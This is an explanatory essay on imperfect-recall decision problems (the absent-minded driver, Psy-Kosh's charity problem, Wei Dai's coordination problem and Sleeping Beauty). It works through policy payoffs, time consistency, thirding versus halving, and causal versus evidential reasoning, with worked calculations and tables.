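# The Absent-Minded Driver, Wei Dai's Coordination Problem and Psy-Kosh's Problem as Tests of Decision Theories

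## Choosing without knowing which instance you are

The absent-minded driver, Psy-Kosh's problem and Wei Dai's coordination problem are puzzles in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. In each, the choice comes up more than once, for one forgetful person, for several people who reason alike, or for two copies of one agent. An *instance* is one occasion of choosing. Before anything happens, it is fairly easy to work out which way of choosing gives the best average result. But when an instance later has to choose alone and reasons about its own situation, a calculation that looks sound can favour a different choice or fail to single out any choice.

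*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver, who sits in a bar planning the trip home. Home is off the highway's second exit, the first exit leads somewhere disastrous, and continuing past both leads to a motel. The intersections look the same, and at the second the driver will not remember having passed the first. Both instances of the driver are on a single route, and neither can tell which one it is. Because the driver reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first, the choice being evaluated affects how likely the driver is to be at each intersection.

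Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, posed a problem in which nobody forgets anything. In its usual version, ten people who want to raise money for the same charity go to separate rooms, and an organiser flips a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider"; if it lands tails, nine of them do. Each decider learns only that they are a decider, and says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity receives a large donation after tails and a small one after heads. If they all say "nay", it receives an amount in between, however the coin landed. If they disagree, it receives nothing. The instances in this problem are different people who have received the same ordinary evidence about a coin.

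In a problem posed by Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each then picks A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if the picks differ and nothing if they match. Each copy knows which one it is. The difficulty is that the copies reason identically but must choose differently to get the money, and they can use only their numbers to do so.

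Nobody in these problems gains at anyone else's expense. The driver has one set of preferences, the ten people all want money for the same charity, and the two copies win or lose together. Selfishness therefore can't explain a bad outcome.

### Trees, information sets and policies

Game theorists draw problems of this sort as decision trees. Play starts at the root and follows branches to a leaf, which is labeled with a numerical payoff. At some nodes, the agent chooses the branch. At others, called *chance nodes*, a coin flip or another outside process determines the branch with fixed probabilities. Psy-Kosh's tree starts with a chance node, while the driver's has none.

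The tree groups decision points into *information sets*. When the agent has to choose, it can tell which set it is in, but it cannot tell apart the points within that set. All the points in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could use the available actions to tell them apart. The driver's two intersections form one information set. Wei Dai's copies have two, one for each number.

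A *policy* (game theorists usually say "strategy") assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every information set. Because the assignment goes to the set and not to the single points in it, no policy can simply have the driver continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. To value a policy, take each leaf, multiply together the probabilities along the path that leads there, multiply the result by the leaf's payoff, and add up over all the leaves:

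U(policy) = Σ P(leaf | policy) × payoff(leaf)

This sum is the policy's *ex ante* expected payoff, its average payoff as judged before the problem starts. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest sum.

This scheme is threatened when an agent forgets things, not when it merely lacks information. An agent has *perfect recall* if any two decision points in the same information set share the same history, meaning the information sets the agent has met on the way there and what it did at each. In that case, as Piccione and Rubinstein note from earlier theory, a policy is optimal beforehand if and only if the agent never reaches an information set at which some other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff. Planning everything at the start and deciding everything on the spot are then equivalent, so it doesn't matter which the agent is really doing. With imperfect recall,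 the two can lead to different choices.

An agent with mildly imperfect recall may forget how a coin landed or which move it made. The driver's condition is odder. At the first intersection, the driver's list of situations and moves so far has a single entry. At the second it would read "intersection, continued, intersection", yet the driver cannot tell the two situations apart. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*, meaning that one path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. They add that it need not involve a failing memory, since a driver with a perfect mental picture of every intersection may still be unable to infer that this one is the seventeenth. They also bar the agent from using any external device to keep track, so the driver cannot mark the dashboard after passing the first exit.

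### Randomising once or every time

An agent can randomise in two ways, and the difference matters when the agent is absentminded. With a *mixed strategy*, the agent randomises once, at the outset, to select a complete deterministic plan (a *pure strategy*), and then follows it. With a *behavioural strategy*, the agent randomises afresh at each decision point, using the same probabilities whenever the same information set comes up.

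Randomizing at each decision can win more than randomizing once at the start. In an invented game, a player says "left" or "right" on two occasions, cannot tell the first from the second, and wins $4 only for left followed by right. The two pure strategies, always left and always right, both win nothing, and so does flipping a coin at the start to choose between them. But if the player flips a new coin on each occasion, left followed by right comes up a quarter of the time, and the average winnings are $1. More generally, a player who says "left" with probability q each time wins with probability q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2.

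A mixed strategy can never beat the best pure strategy, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies. John Isbell showed in 1957 that without absentmindedness a behavioural strategy cannot either, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof. If no path meets an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities that the agent uses there, so moving all the probability onto the best action never lowers the payoff. With absentmindedness, the expected payoff can include products such as q(1 − q), and the best value of q may then lie strictly between 0 and 1. Conversely, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that for any tree with absentmindedness one can choose payoffs such that some behavioural strategy beats every pure one. The driver is in much the same position as the player of the left-right game, since getting home takes one "continue" and one "exit" from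 a single information set.

### Beliefs about where one is

An agent in an information set with several points can ask how likely each point is. Sometimes the agent is uncertain about the world, as when a decider in Psy-Kosh's problem wonders whether the coin fell heads or tails. The driver's uncertainty is different, because the driver could know everything about the highway and the whole course of the night's drive and still not know whether *this* is the first intersection. *Self-locating uncertainty*, also called indexical uncertainty, is uncertainty about which instance one is, or about where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like.

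The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between give her a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. Beauty knows all of this, and when she wakes she has to say how probable heads is. "Halvers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the reasoning on both sides for a problem with the same structure. Applied to Beauty, halvers argue that she was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about it. Thirders count awakenings. The experiment produces one and a half of them on average,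 and only half an awakening, a third of the total, comes from heads. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a probability should measure when the same observation can occur twice in one history. The absent-minded driver problem raises the same disagreement.

### What a choice carries with it

To choose, the agent needs both beliefs about its location and a view of what the other instances do if it chooses one way or the other. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about what that view should be.

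Two copies of one agent are in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff. This is the prisoner's dilemma played against oneself. With the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues use for a pair of twins, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding the choices of other instances fixed. If the other copy cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5r + 2(1 − r) = 3r + 2, so a CDT agent defects whatever r is. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that is the best news, counting what it indicates about the choices of other instances. If the copies are sure to act alike, cooperating indicates a payoff of 3 and defecting indicates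 a payoff of 2, so an EDT agent cooperates.

So two CDT copies get 2 each, and two EDT copies get 3 each. A defender of CDT can correctly answer that neither copy could cause the other to cooperate. But an agent that chose its policy before being copied would have had a causal reason to choose cooperation, because both copies would have inherited the policy. Cooper and colleagues note that, in general, what CDT favours "ex ante" depends on which earlier moment is meant. They evaluate policies evidentially, letting everything that depends on the agent's policy vary with it.

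*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) extends the definitions to forgetful agents, whose "other instance" may be the same person an hour earlier. Suppose the agent is following some policy, reaches an information set, and considers departing from the policy. A CDT agent assumes it departs only on this visit and follows the policy on every other visit to the same information set. An EDT agent assumes it makes the same departure on every visit, past and future.

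Suppose a player in the left-right game has the policy "always right" and considers saying "left". The CDT player imagines saying "left" on this occasion and "right" on the other, which wins the $4 only if this is the first occasion, because the order matters. The EDT player imagines saying "left" both times, which never wins. No pure strategy can guarantee left followed by right, so the CDT player is considering a combination that was not available at the planning stage.

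The value the CDT player assigns to the one-off switch depends on the probability that this is the first occasion. Tewolde and colleagues therefore split reasoning at the moment of choice into a rule for beliefs about location and an assumption about what else changes with the present choice, either of which can change without the other. A further choice is whether to optimise a single move or to find the best whole policy and carry out the part that applies.

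In their formulation, an EDT departure from the policy applies only within one information set, and the policy still determines everything else. This works for the driver, but Wei Dai's problem depends on what copy 1's choice of A would indicate about copy 2. The formulation doesn't specify this, because the copies have different numbers and so are in different information sets.

### How the problems came together

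Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, in the paper that gave game trees their modern form. He also proved that the two ways of randomising are interchangeable under perfect recall, meaning that for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, game theorists mostly ignored imperfect recall after that, probably because nobody was sure how to interpret it.

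In Isbell's 1957 paper, the forgetful player can be a person or an organisation of many agents who share one interest and act on different occasions. The organisation "forgets" because its agents cannot easily communicate or because it has to keep their instructions simple. Its policy is the full set of those instructions. On this reading, a driver who cannot remember the last exit and a team whose members cannot phone each other face the same kind of problem, so Psy-Kosh's problem, which involves ten people in separate rooms, belongs with the absent-minded driver.

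Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, where they describe a team with limited communication as a single "meta-player" with imperfect recall. The 2023 paper had already suggested that when users run the same AI program in many places and the copies do not share what they know, it can be useful to treat the copies as one agent.

Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper focused on absentmindedness and called the driver's predicament a paradox. Replies came quickly, and there were enough of them that Piccione and Rubinstein sorted them into classes in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry found the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it contained any inconsistency.

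The other two problems come from LessWrong. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent judges its choices by the payoff it would have expected before observing anything, and introduced the driver problem to the forum as a test case. The same year, in a discussion about copies of a person who wake up in green or red rooms, Psy-Kosh asked whether the copying had anything to do with the difficulty, and showed that the puzzle remained when ordinary people replaced the copies. Wei Dai found the coordination problem in 2010 while looking for faults in the first version of UDT. Late that year Vladimir Slepnev restated Psy-Kosh's problem in the version with ten people, and in 2014 he wrote a short post that treated all three problems as trees for a single player with imperfect recall, much as Isbell had treated his organisation.

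## The driver's plan and the second thoughts at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein assign a payoff of 0 to turning off at the first exit, 4 to turning off at the second (home), and 1 to driving past both (the motel). Because the two intersections form one information set, a policy for the whole trip is a single number p, the probability of continuing at each intersection.

The driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel by continuing twice, which has probability p². The first exit adds nothing to the sum, so the ex ante payoff is

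U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan to make in the bar is therefore to exit with probability 1/3 at every intersection, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Even with this plan, the driver on average gets home on only two trips out of nine, lands in the disastrous area on three and sleeps at the motel on four.

A driver who cannot randomise has only two policies, always exit (p = 0, worth 0) and always continue (p = 1, worth 1). Neither gets the driver home, so the best plan is to continue and end up at the motel. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection would do better, since p = 1/2 is worth 1.25.

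### Why a coin helps this driver

The driver's problem illustrates Isbell's result that only an absentminded agent can gain from fresh randomisation. Suppose the driver could tell the intersections apart, and continued with probability p₁ at the first and p₂ at the second. The expected payoff would be p₁(4 − 3p₂), which is linear in each probability, so the driver would continue for sure at the first intersection, exit for sure at the second, and collect 4 without randomising. Absentmindedness forces p₁ and p₂ to equal a single probability p, so the expected payoff becomes p(4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 2/3.

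If the motel paid 2 or more instead of 1, randomising would not help the driver, because always continuing would be the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein use the pattern of the left-right game to find payoffs that make randomising useful in a given tree with absentmindedness. They pick a path on which the agent acts differently on two visits to the same information set, then put a payoff of 1 at the end of that path and 0 everywhere else. The driver's problem follows this pattern but adds a smaller payoff at the motel.

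With more intersections, the payoff curve has a higher degree. Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example with three identical intersections, where the payoff is 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, and 1 for continuing three times. The expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³, a cubic. The best pure plan is again to continue at every intersection, which gives 1, but continuing with probability 20/27 gives about 1.83.

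### Second thoughts without a coin

If the driver cannot randomise, the best available plan is to continue at every intersection, which leads to the motel and yields 1. This plan takes the driver through both intersections on every trip, so when the driver reaches one, it seems natural to assign probability 1/2 to each. Exiting now would then yield 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 2. The driver therefore seems to have a good reason to abandon the best plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

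A driver who acts on that reason will exit at the first intersection and get 0, because the driver has the same information there as at the second and will reason the same way.

Piccione and Rubinstein take the reasoning one step further. A driver who is persuaded to exit can infer that the same argument would have worked at any earlier intersection. This must therefore be the first intersection, where the driver should continue. But a driver who plans to continue again gives each intersection probability 1/2, and exiting looks good again. The reasoning is circular, and neither pure plan is stable.

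### Second thoughts with a coin

One might suspect that the trouble comes from denying the driver a coin. It doesn't. Suppose the driver left the bar with the policy p = 2/3 and, on reaching an intersection, reconsiders. Let a be the probability, in the driver's own estimation, that this is the first intersection. If it is, the whole trip lies ahead and a policy p is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, the driver will get home with probability 1 − p and reach the motel with probability p, which is worth 4 − 3p. The driver therefore maximises

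a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p)

Setting the slope to zero gives p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or p = 0 if a is below 3/7. This matches the original plan of p = 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is certain that this is the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable. A driver who follows p = 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, which suggests a = 0.6. The formula then gives p = 1/3.

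At the exit, the driver calculates that lowering the probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But under the calculation made at the bar, the same change lowers it from 4/3 to 1, which the driver could get without a coin by always continuing.

The two calculations disagree because they treat the chance of reaching the second intersection differently. The ex ante payoff is p × (4 − 3p), which is that chance times the expected payoff from there. Exiting more readily raises the second factor but makes the driver less likely to get that far. In the calculation on the road, the term for the second intersection is (1 − a)(4 − 3p), where the driver takes having got there for granted and so replaces p with a fixed number, 1 − a. Any weight on this term makes exiting more attractive than it was in the ex ante calculation.

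This calculation also assumes that the new p applies at the present intersection and at any later one, but doesn't change whatever brought the driver here. The assumption falls between those of the CDT agent, who departs from the plan on this visit only, and the EDT agent, who departs from it on every visit.

Having switched to 1/3, the driver is no better settled. If a always reflects how often a driver following p visits each intersection, then a = 1/(1 + p), and the formula for the new policy simplifies to 2/3 − p/2. Some values:

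| Policy being followed (p) | Ex ante payoff | Probability of first intersection (a) | Policy the driver would switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The driver wants to keep the policy already in use only if p = 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy *time consistent* if, at every information set that the agent reaches under it, no other policy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff given the agent's beliefs there. Time consistency doesn't depend on the policy's expected payoff at the start. In the driver's problem, the only optimal policy is not time consistent. The only time-consistent policy has an expected payoff of 32/27 at the start, a ninth less than the optimal policy's.

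Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the test is demanding. It lets the driver assume that the new p will still apply at the next intersection. A driver who has just revised one plan, and who will be in the same state of mind there, would be naive to count on that.

The difficulty arises even when the best plan involves no randomising. In another of their examples, a player goes left or right at two junctions that look alike, and then at a third that looks different, by which time the player has forgotten the earlier turns. Going left at all three pays 1, going left and then right twice pays 3, and every other sequence pays 0. The player may randomise, but the best policy is to go left every time. Yet a player who is following that policy, and who reaches a look-alike junction and thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, calculates that going right from there on is worth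 1.5.

With p = 2/3, even a driver who never considers changing the plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at an intersection. Grove and Halpern made this point in one of the 1997 replies that Piccione and Rubinstein discuss. Before setting out, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse the same offer on reaching an intersection, even though the driver was certain to reach one.

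### Changes of mind in the laboratory

Experimenters have tried to test whether people really plan one thing and then do another, but to do this they have to make people forget. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, used distraction. Students at the University of Arkansas saw a series of small road maps on a handheld device and had five seconds per map to choose "stay" or "exit" and also match a letter for money. Each map appeared twice, with others in between, and the first choice counted for the first exit and the second for the second. The distraction seems to have worked, since the students recognised maps hardly better than chance in a later memory test. Finally, with no time limit, they made one choice per map for a few of the maps. That choice applied to both exits and represented planning in the bar.

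One map paid 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 for staying on the road, which are the driver's payoffs with 1 added to each. On this map, 65% of the students took the first exit, the worst outcome. Comparing the two phases, Deck and Sarangi found that 54% chose to stay on the road when planning but had taken the first exit, while 24% had done what they planned.

That looks like the paradox, but other maps in the same experiment make it hard to say how many students were reasoning like the driver. Two of them paid 1, 4, 3 and 2, 5, 4, which is the same problem with a dollar added to each payoff. On both maps the plan is to stay, and the calculation at the exit gives the same answer. Yet 36% took the first exit on one map and 64% on the other, and 64% is almost the same as the share who exited on the map where the calculation does favor exiting. The students also had to act in a hurry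 after planning at leisure, which could by itself produce a gap between their plans and their actions.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan, in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, asked participants for their strategies separately at a planning stage and at an action stage. They found systematic inconsistencies in four variations of the experiment and with ten sets of payoffs, and concluded that people who cannot commit themselves are prone to them. The temptation is therefore probably real, whatever its cause, but the experiment doesn't settle whether a rational driver should give in to it.

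### Two principles that cannot both hold

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a clash between two rules that both sound sensible. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when carrying it out, unless they have learned something or their tastes have changed. The driver knew from the start that an intersection was coming and wants the same things as before, so the plan stands. The second is to always choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given one's current beliefs. Following this rule, the driver without a coin exited, and the driver with one switched from 2/3 to 1/3.

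Economists have long studied people who abandon their own plans, but the usual cases are easier to understand because the person's tastes change or they learn something. Someone who resolves in the evening to get up at six may prefer to sleep when six comes, and someone who plans a picnic may wake to rain. The driver's preferences over the three destinations never change, and nothing happens between making the plan and carrying it out except that the driver reaches an exit.

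Not everyone accepts that this is a conflict. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) grants that the driver evaluates policies differently once on the road, because circumstances have changed in a way the driver expected all along. But it denies that this gives the driver any real reason to abandon the plan. This is close to the view of Aumann and colleagues, who hold that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ without contradicting each other. Since both deny that the new evaluation should change the driver's mind, they have to explain what is wrong with the calculation that seems to recommend switching. Aumann and colleagues do so by letting the driver choose only the present move.

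Aumann and colleagues complained that nobody had yet described an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is also impossible to produce the barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves. If a scenario must include a consistent account of how the driver reasons, then by definition it contains no paradox.

Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim to know which rule should be rejected. In their first paper they call commitment to the best ex ante policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The payoffs support this, since a driver who sticks to the plan averages 4/3 and one who settles on the time-consistent policy averages 32/27. That is a reason to distrust the second rule here, but it doesn't show where the rule goes wrong.

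One suggestion in the 1997 paper is that the rule does not apply to the driver. In Leonard Savage's theory, the standard foundation for maximising expected utility, the agent is uncertain about the *state* of the world, and the state must not depend on what the agent does. "This is the second intersection" fails that condition, because whether the driver gets there depends on the driver's own choice at the first. On this view, expected-payoff reasoning is sound in general, but the driver has applied it to a case it does not cover. The driver may then have a good estimate of a but no accepted way to use it in choosing.

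### Type Y or N

In their reply to the critics, Piccione and Rubinstein restate the conflict using a computer program. The driver runs the program at every intersection, and it takes the payoffs of a problem like the driver's and prints the "rational" policy. A final line then lets the driver type Y to carry out that policy, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some stated probability p* at every intersection.

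If the program really computes the rational policy, it seems that the driver should type Y whatever p* is. Suppose it prints the best ex ante policy, p = 2/3, and the driver believes that at any earlier intersection they would have typed Y. Then a = 0.6 and typing Y is worth 1.6. Typing N is worth

1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*²

which is more than 1.6 for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. So a driver who maximises expected payoff will throw away the best policy in exchange for almost anything that exits more often, including p* = 0.01, which is worth about 0.04 from the bar.

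Only the time-consistent policy, p = 4/9, passes the test for every p*. (The reply mistakenly prints 5/9 as the probability of continuing here. That is the probability of exiting, as given a few pages earlier in the same paper. A driver who continued with probability 5/9 would want to switch to 7/18.) But Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that 4/9 is the rational policy. They remark that it is easy to devise a different test that 4/9 would fail. For example, if the question were asked in the bar, the driver would type N for p* = 2/3.

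### What the tree leaves out

Each policy passes one reasonable test and fails another, which Piccione and Rubinstein take as a sign that the model itself is ambiguous. A decision tree specifies the possible moves, what the agent can tell apart, and the payoffs. It does not specify whether the agent makes a plan before starting, whether it can choose when to make its decisions, whether it can change its plan along the way and then change it again, or whether it has anything to randomise with. Under perfect recall, none of this affects what a rational agent achieves, so nobody had needed to specify it. For the driver, these details determine whether the best policy is worth 1 or 4/3, and whether it will still look best at the exit.

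An example without absentmindedness helps show that the gap is in the model. An agent learns how a coin landed, makes a move, and forgets the result before making a final move. It would like to choose the final move while it still remembers the result. Whether it can do so depends on the situation the decision tree represents. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer in the field who can see the enemy but cannot describe the enemy's position to the officer in charge of the artillery. The field officer may still be able to send the order to fire. In another army, the field officer might be unable to send even that, and the same tree would describe both cases.

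The coin in the driver's pocket is a similar detail. Aumann and colleagues had supposed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that the version without randomising was not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, saying that the paradox appears there in full strength. They argued that being rational means choosing well from a given set of options, and that rationality does not require the set to include a randomising device. This seems right, and it matters for any proposed solution, because a rule that solves the problem only by setting p = 2/3 does not help a driver who cannot randomise.

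It is also unclear what triggers the second thoughts. Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reconsiders only on first reaching the information set. In that case a = 1 and the formula gives p = 2/3, as planned. One defense is that a driver who wants to change the plan can infer that this is the first intersection, since they would have changed it at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who learns something from wanting to change the plan should also learn something from not wanting to. Once the driver has confirmed the plan and driven on, they could be at the second intersection.

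Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that the paradox disappears when someone fills in these details. But the respondents filled them in differently, and not all of them defended the ex ante policy. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves concluded that decision theory cannot give a sharp answer for the driver, and that a theorist can at most clarify the logic of the various ways of analysing the problem.

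## How likely is it that this is the first exit?

The probability of 0.6 that the driver gave to the first intersection comes from counting visits. With p = 2/3, nine average trips include nine visits to the first intersection and six to the second. One could instead count trips, which gives 2/3. Three of the nine trips end at the first exit, so on those the driver can only be at the first intersection. The other six reach both intersections, and on those the driver is equally likely to be at either. The probability of being at the first intersection is then (3 + 3)/9.

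### Visits and trips

Counting visits is *thirding*, which weights each decision point by how often the agent visits it on average. If P(h) is the probability that the agent's policy leads through point h, then an agent in information set X believes

P(at h | in X) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summing over all points h′ in X

The driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p, so he assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs "consistent", and Tewolde and colleagues call the rule *generalized thirding*. The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, but its denominator is not a probability. It is the average number of intersections he reaches per trip, which is 5/3 when p = 2/3.

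Counting trips is *halving*, which keeps the prior probability of each complete history and divides it among the decision points in it. If a history z passes through X a total of K(z) times, each visit gets an equal share:

P(at h | in X) = Σ [P(z)/K(z)] / P(X is reached), summing over the histories z that pass through h

The history that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p and one visit. The histories that continue to the second intersection have total probability p and two visits each, so half of p goes to the first intersection, for a total of 1 − p + p/2 = 1 − p/2. Piccione and Rubinstein call these beliefs "Z-consistent", after Z, their symbol for the set of complete histories. The *generalized double halving* of Tewolde and colleagues gives each history z that passes through X the probability P(z)/P(X is reached), without dividing it among the visits.

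| Probability of continuing (p) | First intersection, thirding | First intersection, halving | Continuing here if this is the first intersection, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The rules agree at both ends of the table. Under either rule, then, a driver who has no coin and always continues gives each intersection probability 1/2, so choosing between the rules does not remove that driver's wish to exit. The rules also agree whenever no path passes through an information set twice, because every K(z) is then 1 and both formulas reduce to Bayes' theorem.

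### A coin that seems to change its odds

The last column of the table shows an odd consequence of halving. With p = 2/3, the driver is about to toss a coin that says "continue" two times in three. Under halving, the driver gives probability p/2 to being at the first intersection and continuing, and 1 − p to being there and exiting. So

P(continue | first intersection) = (p/2) / (1 − p/2) = p/(2 − p)

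which is 1/2, not 2/3. If somebody tells the driver that this is the first intersection, and the driver updates in the ordinary way, the driver must think exiting as likely as continuing, although the coin gives it only one chance in three. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, p/(2 − p) is smaller than p, so halving always makes an exit at the first intersection look likelier than the coin does. Under thirding, the driver's belief matches the coin.

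Schwarz (2008) derives and accepts this result in *The Absentminded Driver*. Many people would take it as a reason to reject halving. Elga's case for answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem relies on the same intuition, that once Beauty learns it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. Halving instead gives heads a probability of 2/3 after she learns it is Monday.

Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, agrees with Elga about what Beauty should believe on learning that it is Monday, but points out that she doesn't learn it. If the experimenters sometimes told her the day, "awake and told it is Monday" would be a separate information set. Each history would pass through it at most once, and a halver would assign heads a probability of 1/2 there. Similarly, a driver who could sometimes read a sign saying "first exit" would, on reading it, assign the coin's outcomes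 their objective chances. This reply is consistent, but its drawback is that what the halver believes at an unmarked intersection, supposing it is the first, is no longer a guide to what the halver should believe on learning that it is.

Thirding has an awkward consequence too. Halpern imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The experimenters wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She goes to sleep almost certain of heads and, if she is a thirder, wakes up 99% sure of tails, although she knew that she would wake up either way. Halpern proves that halving avoids such shifts, because a halver who may lose track of the time but otherwise forgets nothing always updates beliefs about which history is under way by ordinary conditioning. Thirders don't, even in the standard problem, where their probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 without any news.

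### A bet at every visit

Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view about which rule is right, but they offer an argument against halving. In their example, a fair coin sends a player left or right. The player makes one decision on the left, and on the right makes a second decision if they continue after the first. All three decision points look the same. A player who always continues is in Beauty's position, with left as heads and right as tails. Thirding gives each point probability 1/3, while halving gives 1/2 to the point on the left and 1/4 to each point on the right.

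Suppose someone offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 on the left and loses $1 on the right. The halver values it at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, a gain of 5 cents, and accepts. But the offer comes at every visit, so on the right the halver accepts twice and loses $2. The average result is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2, a loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'". The thirder values each bet at (1.10 − 1 − 1)/3, a loss of 30 cents, and refuses. The player makes 1.5 visits on average, so losing 30 cents per visit gives the halver's average loss of 45 cents.

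The halver loses money on average because the bet is offered at every visit and the stakes add up. Halpern describes two other arrangements for Beauty. In one, she answers at every waking, but the bet is settled only once per experiment. In the other, she is offered the bet at only one waking, and if the coin lands tails, an adversary chooses which one. Under either arrangement, the bet in Piccione and Rubinstein's example would earn 5 cents on average, as the halver calculated, and the thirder would be wrong to turn it down.

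Halpern also shows how a bookmaker can use the settle-once arrangement against a thirder. Before the experiment, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. When she wakes, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, knowing that she will pay and collect only once however often she accepts. A thirder finds both prices fair and loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a pair of bets that guarantees a loss for a halver, with the waking bet settled every time she wakes.

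A halver has another answer that leaves the terms of the bet unchanged. Someone who accepts on the right will accept at both visits, since nothing distinguishes them. The halver can therefore count the loss on the right as $2, get 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45, and refuse. This seems a good answer, but it needs more than a belief about location, because it also assumes that the choice at the other visit matches the present one. That is why Tewolde and colleagues pair halving with EDT and thirding with CDT.

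In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves a general version of the argument for problems he calls "additive", in which a choice at one visit affects neither later visits nor the payoffs from choices at other visits. In these problems, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest ex ante payoff, while a halver who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. This is because each visit contributes to the ex ante payoff in proportion to the prior probability of the history it belongs to, and thirding weights the visits in the same proportion.

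Yet Conitzer doesn't think this settles the matter, and another of his examples shows why. Beauty will wake exactly three times, and each time she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes she presses the same button on the other two occasions, pressing Right now gains her $100, whether that button is Left or Right. So she presses Right every time and ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left.

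Conitzer then adds a coin toss to decide which game Beauty plays. With probability 99% she plays this game, and with probability 1% she plays one that pays $100 for each press of Left. She wakes three times in both, so halvers and thirders agree that she should be 99% sure of being in the first game, and she presses Right. She averages $99. A Beauty who mistakenly swaps the two probabilities presses Left and averages $201, but nobody would say that her beliefs are better. Conitzer notes that a halver can also deny that someone who has woken up should still try to maximise the payoff expected before the experiment.

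### What the trip is worth on the road

Thirding also makes the driver's valuation of the trip rise from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 on the road. Grove and Halpern (1997) set out to explain this puzzle in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. At the first intersection the whole trip lies ahead, so it is still worth 4/3, and at the second it is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. Thirding weights these values by 3/5 and 2/5, which gives 8/5.

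The increase comes from a change in how likely each destination seems:

| Destination | Payoff | In the bar | On the road, thirding | On the road, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Home | 4 | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | 1 | 4/9 | 8/15 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 8/5 | 4/3 |

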